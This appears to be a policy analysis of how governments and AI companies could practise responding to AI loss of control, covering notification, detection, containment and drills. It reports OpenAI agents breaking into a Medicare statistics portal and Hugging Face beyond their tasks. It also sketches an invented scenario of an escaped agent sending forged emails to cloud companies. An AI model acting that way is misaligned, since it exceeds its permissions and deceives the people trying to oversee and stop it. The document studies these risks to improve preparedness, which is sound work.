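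CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes its subject as cyber incidents that involve an AI-enabled system. The exercise concerned "threats we are seeing now" and how companies and the government could tell each other about them, rather than loss of control. In one such incident, a criminal might trick a company's chatbot into revealing customer records, but the company could still turn the chatbot off. An exercise on threats that people already see will rarely uncover a need that only a new threat would create.

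CISA ran the series to produce the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. In the first exercise, participants looked for opportunities to share information and examined how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in several stages. In the second, CISA tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. It planned to use the lessons from both exercises in the final version.

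The exercises contributed the playbook's subject matter, which was who shares what with whom, and at least one round of corrections. Louisiana never got that far with the Hurricane Pam draft. The agency succeeded partly because it asked for something people can produce by talking. The companies already had staff who respond to incidents, and the government already had people who collect reports, but they lacked agreed ways to work together. Responders to a loss of control would need such agreements too. A company that cannot reach its own AI system could use the playbook to find out whom to tell, but it would still need a way to stop the system.

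### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies also hold exercises, though little about them is public. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with AI agents breaking out of a company's internal tests or with someone misusing an already available model.

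The rehearsals Curi describes are mainly about politics. Executives expect a public and political revolt, and their planning focuses on briefing members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. They have also considered that a ban might fail because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and people can already download many open-weight models. Emergency planners tend to neglect such consequences, and none of the other exercises examined them so closely. But rehearsing testimony to Congress does not give a company practice in finding and stopping an escaped system.

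OpenAI told Curi that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Either company may also rehearse containment in detail without Curi's sources in policy and management knowing about it.

In *The Day After 2*, a critical response to the article, Lawson (2026) argues that cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years. Experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. News organisations then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Lawson is right to criticise this last step, and the criticism also applies to RAND's scenarios. The way four groups of players responded to an AI attack in Los Angeles does not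 show how likely such an attack is. The expectation that governments act late is better supported, given what happened after the anthrax letters and Hurricane Katrina.

The companies could help most with the items in RAND's table that need an arrangement between governments and industry. They have the AI experts whom the players wanted, and they know which of their own systems they can switch off and how quickly. If a company went through the shutdown request with its engineers and published the result, governments would learn which parts of the request were already possible, which the fifty players in the four runs could only guess.

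## Which parts of a response to AI loss of control could be practised now?

Even if AI companies told governments which of their systems they can switch off, a government would still have to hear about an escape in time to ask for a shutdown. Containing the system is one of seven functions in a response. The others are detecting the problem, notifying those who need to know, attributing it to a source, deciding how serious it is, keeping essential services running and informing the public.

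To practise a function properly, people need a plan to follow, someone responsible for it, and a standard to measure it against. The published frameworks for loss of control supply these unevenly. Somani and colleagues cover detection, escalation and containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals mainly with containment and its aftermath, and deliberately leaves out detection and verification. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that is mostly about prevention, such as limiting an AI system's access and permissions. It also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to enact, which have yet to be written.

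The table gives a judgement for each function, based on these frameworks and on current law.

| Function | Plan | Owner | Standard | What people could practise now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers' own monitoring | The developer, for systems it runs | None shared | Finding planted incidents in a developer's records |
| Notify | Partly | The developer, then whoever receives the notice | Deadlines in some state laws | Nearly all of it |
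| Attribute | No | Unclear | None | Exchanging records between victims and developers |
| Decide | Outlines only | Varies by country | No agreed threshold | Classifying invented incidents |
| Contain | For machines the operator controls | The operator, and nobody clear beyond that | None shared | Switching off one's own systems |
| Keep services running | Yes | Utilities, hospitals, emergency managers | Often | Nearly all of it |
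| Inform the public | Yes, in general form | Emergency managers | Yes | Everything except what to advise |

### Ninety-two days to the Prime Minister's office

Notification is the easiest AI-specific function to measure, and a case from 2026 shows which parts of it take time. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept any access, and nothing suggests that the company had trouble stopping it. The breach was therefore not a loss of control in the strict sense, but somebody still had to notify the Australian government.

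Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had documented it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had the email but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
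| Total | | 92 |

The Prime Minister dated the breach to 18 June, which makes the delay before OpenAI's email 84 days instead of 83. The difference is probably due to time zones. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so it may have known slightly earlier.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for how it handled the response. Waiting for a complete account is an understandable mistake, and people can practise avoiding it. In a drill, a company's staff could receive three confirmed facts and a list of unknowns, and have an hour to send a useful warning.

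The Australian side had its own delays. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to validate it on Monday. OpenAI had offered a briefing in the email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived.

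Services Australia also had a 24-hour cyber security centre, so people who could act on the email were probably awake when it arrived. A drill could have shown, at almost no cost, that nobody read the inbox at night. Somebody would send a test message to the public address at 2.42 a.m. and time how long it took to reach a person who could act on it. Like the expired password in Central City, this problem is hard to find through discussion, because everyone in the room assumes that somebody reads the inbox.

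### What starts the clock

California and New York have set deadlines for developers to report AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. In the version legislators passed in 2025, this period starts when the developer learns of an incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Legislators have since amended the act, so a company planning a drill would need to check the final wording.

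Neither law governed the Medicare case. New York's was not yet in force, and California's covers reports to Californian authorities about a defined set of serious incidents, not warnings to a foreign government about a breached website. Their deadlines are still useful for comparison. Counted from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. With the other delays unchanged, the Prime Minister's office would have heard after 78 or 66 days, respectively, instead of 92.

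Most of the delay would therefore have remained, because it came before OpenAI had documented anything. A deadline that starts at discovery does nothing to speed up discovery, and it slightly favours a company that doesn't look very hard. New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a company to put off reaching a conclusion, but a company that never reviews its records won't form such a belief.

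The laws also apply only above a threshold. Stix and colleagues note that SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, but under the statute it must cause death or bodily injury. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies generally decide how, when and what to report. A notification exercise should therefore include incidents near the threshold, so that staff practise deciding whether to report as well as filling in the form.

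Australia may soon have its own standard. After the breach, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings, so other countries can't learn much from the reasoning behind the recommendations.

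Organisations can practise now without waiting for any legislature. Fifteen days is a reasonable limit for a written report, but far too long for a warning about a system that is still running. A company and an agency could agree that two named people will speak within four hours of the first suspicion, then test whether they can meet that limit on a Sunday.

### Detecting, attributing and deciding

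The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to review billions of training and evaluation runs, and the review uncovered the Medicare breach. Somani and colleagues say detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. They also warn that models may behave differently when tested, and that experts disagree about which warning signs matter most.

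A developer could still drill its monitoring staff. An outside team might plant records of ten invented incidents among the real ones and measure how many the staff found and how quickly. A good score would apply only to incidents like the planted ones. It would not cover open-weight models, because no single company holds the records.

Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may be much easier to detect than smaller ones. That is plausible, but responders may also detect them too late. Somani and colleagues point out that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

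Attribution in the Medicare case was simple because the developer admitted responsibility. To practise a harder case, an agency could send the access records from an invented break-in to five AI companies and ask each whether its agents were responsible. The organisers would time the answers and compare them with the truth. If all five companies say no, the agent may be running on a copy that none of them controls, or one company may have poor records. Before a real case, an agency would benefit from knowing how often it can tell these possibilities apart, because its whole response might depend on the answer, as it did for RAND's players.

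The next function is deciding what kind of emergency it is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes. Class 0 requires nothing more drastic than disrupting a single data centre, Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure, and Class 2 justifies widespread emergency shutdowns. Higher classes need approval from more senior people. The classes help in working out who should be involved, but because they sort incidents by the response they deserve, an official who has just seen some strange logs can't use them to work out what to look for.

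The playbook by Stix and colleagues instead uses severity (how much harm an event does) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). It separates minor events from national ones with an economic threshold that the US government already uses for other hazards. The threshold is more objective, but officials can add up the losses only after they occur.

Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* reports that China's national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. Australia's crisis framework, by contrast, assigns a leader and a plan to each listed hazard, but AI incidents don't clearly match any of them. The closest match is cyber incidents, for which the cybersecurity minister leads the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* asked the rapid review to examine thresholds, roles and escalation pathways, which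 suggests that the government considered all three unsettled.

Officials could test a draft threshold in an hour, even if no one knows how to stop an AI system. Six of them would separately read twelve short descriptions of invented incidents and write down how serious each one is and who should take charge. If they agreed on only four of the twelve, the threshold would need rewriting.

### Containment, in general terms

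Gruetzemacher divides containment by the cause of the loss of control. In an accidental loss of control, many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic stop installed in advance that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdowns. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, so they take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that it is safe to relax it.

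A company could drill a circuit-breaker in its own facility now. Staff would trigger it, check that everything it should stop has stopped, and time the return to service. They could also test whether the system is left disconnected when the circuit-breaker itself fails, which Gruetzemacher considers essential. This would be a real drill with a pass mark, but it would cover only machines the company can reach.

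Beyond a single facility, it is unclear who owns the response and who has the authority to act. Gruetzemacher says that preparing for escalation needs national-security authorisation and is politically difficult. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI regulation, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, enforceable containment and a power to stop. A minister can rehearse a decision without having the power to enforce it, but the exercise should record that the power is missing.

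After stopping the system, responders also need to remove the threat. If they restore networks and computers first, they may have to start again. Gruetzemacher calls removing the threat "threat neutralisation" and describes the tools proposed for the adversarial case as hypothetical. A containment standard would therefore have to specify how responders will know that the system is gone, and there is no agreed test for this.

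The framework is weakest on verification. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. Yet the most drastic measures would need extremely high-confidence verification, which he concedes may not arrive quickly. Officials could practise ordering these measures, but practice would not improve the evidence available to them.

### Services and public messages

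Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so practising living without networks also makes containment more feasible. Utilities already do some of this. CalMutuals (2026), an association of Californian water companies, invited its members to a national Environmental Protection Agency drill in which water utilities would have to work with little or no internet or telephone service, and without email, cloud services or remote access to their control systems.

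One of RAND's four groups worried about nearly the same conditions when it realised that AI agents might have compromised the telephone network. An operator who has to open a valve by hand doesn't need to know whether a person, a program or a storm took the network down. Success is also easy to judge by whether the water keeps flowing. US law provides for more of this practice. PolicyRisk's *National Cyber Exercise Program* (2026) summarises a statute under which a federal exercise programme should, where possible, simulate the partial or total loss of government or critical infrastructure networks.

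Emergency managers also know how to inform the public, and FEMA has a standard target for it. But the Medicare correspondence shows that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A company and a government could practise agreeing on a statement within two hours, including what to do if they disagree. Advice to the public would be harder to write. Central City can tell residents to close their windows, but officials have no equivalent instruction for people whose phones, cars or bank accounts depend on systems that an AI agent may be using.

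### National Level Exercise 2026

The United States is already holding a large exercise that covers some of these functions. FEMA runs a National Level Exercise every two years, which ends in a full-scale exercise with thousands of participants. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) reports that the current one began in April 2026 and will conclude in 2027. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation has facilitated cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and participants must coordinate the response to the consequences. The participants include the State of Colorado, federal agencies and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electricity companies.

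The exercise's objectives include coordinating the federal government, tracking the situation, managing resources, sharing information and testing messages to the public. Participants would therefore practise much of four functions: notifying, deciding who does what, keeping services running and informing the public. A team that can coordinate repairs to a damaged power grid will already be partly prepared if an AI agent causes the damage.

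The stated objectives leave out the functions that set loss of control apart: detecting that an AI system has escaped, working out whether anyone is directing it, and containing it. The adversary in the scenario is a group of people, whom investigators can identify and perhaps arrest. The named participants include no AI developer or cloud company, although the published list gives only examples. Responders to a loss of control would need both, probably in the first hour.

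FEMA could add an AI scenario later, but not on its own authority. The priorities of the Principals Committee, the body RAND's players imitated, often guide the choice of subject. Exercises are also supposed to alternate between adversaries and natural disasters, though the 2022 earthquake exercise was followed by a hurricane exercise in 2024. Loss of control doesn't clearly belong to either category. It would be quicker to hold a separate tabletop exercise for the same participants after the current programme ends. They would learn that nobody was directing the attack and say which of their decisions they would change.

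Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well any of this works, because the government does not publish reports on the results of National Level Exercises. In 2020, Congress's audit office found that FEMA had no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and has since set up a system to prioritise after-action reports and set deadlines for them.

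### Starting with the game

HSEEP's order suits functions that already have plans. For a capability that nobody has, planners might do better to start with a game, then write down what capability is missing, hold a workshop, build a prototype, run a drill and finish with a functional exercise. This order is not a FEMA recommendation, and the example that follows is invented.

In the game, separate teams play Central City's water utility, an AI developer, two cloud companies and the state government. An AI agent is running on rented machines that its developer can't reach. The state's team emails both cloud companies and asks them to suspend the machines. One refuses, because the agent has already sent it forged emails and this could be another. The other suspends the machines at once, along with the system that dispatches the city's ambulances. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide*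 describes a broadly similar real exercise, in which participants concentrated on the problems that could arise rather than on solutions.

Before they leave, the players write down what they lacked: "Within 30 minutes of a confirmed loss of control, (owner) will deliver a stop request to (number) cloud companies by a route that lets each one verify it." Someone then asks people outside the room whether such a route already exists. If it does, the city needs only an introduction and can skip the remaining steps.

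The workshop comes next because its participants now have something specific to agree on. Lawyers and engineers from the companies and the state settle who may issue a request, whether a company has to obey it, and who pays if a hospital loses its records. If they can't identify anyone with the authority to issue the request, a drill on it would be a waste of time. The work should stop there, and the state should take the question to its legislature.

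Next, a small team builds the cheapest version that could work, perhaps a telephone link that avoids the public networks and a set of printed codes in each company's safe. This step isn't an exercise, so HSEEP has no exercise type for it. It needs a budget, engineers and permission to fail. If the link doesn't work, the team changes the design or revises the written statement to ask for something less ambitious.

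The drill tests the prototype at three in the morning. The first request takes 70 minutes because the night supervisor can't open the safe, but the fourth takes 22. In the functional exercise, the state has to send requests while the hospital, the ambulance service and a television reporter are all calling. The staff discover they also need a list of machines that nobody should suspend without warning.

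By the end of the sequence, the state can deliver a stop request that companies will believe. It still doesn't know whether suspending the machines would stop the agent, and finding out would need a separate statement and prototype. The sequence is also slow. On DHS's model timelines, the four exercises alone would take 32 months if each began only after the final report on the previous one. A small group that kept its reports to a page could go much faster, and would probably need to for this hazard.

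### The risk of false confidence

Practising the parts that are ready could do harm. Officials who rehearse notification, coordination and public messages every year will collect a list of strengths, and may come to believe they are prepared for a loss of control when nobody has practised stopping anything. The Manchester survey gives this worry some support, because staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained but did not rate their performance any higher. HSToday reports that Erik Hooks, a former deputy administrator of FEMA, said during an exercise series that existing playbooks and legal authorities don't fully fit failures that cascade from one system to another, even in ordinary cyberattacks.

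The usual reply is that the shared functions matter in any crisis, so practising them would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped. Services Australia's unread inbox would have delayed a warning about a human hacker just as long, and a water utility that can run without the internet is better prepared for a hurricane. Containment also depends on these functions, because people have to know about a system before they can order its shutdown.

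This reply is a convincing reason to practise, but it doesn't remove the risk, which comes from what officials conclude afterwards. Organisers can reduce that risk through the exercise's design. For example, in the last hour of an exercise on loss of control, controllers could announce that the shutdown has failed and the AI system is still running. The players would probably have no good answer, and the after-action report would have to list containment as a failure with no owner.
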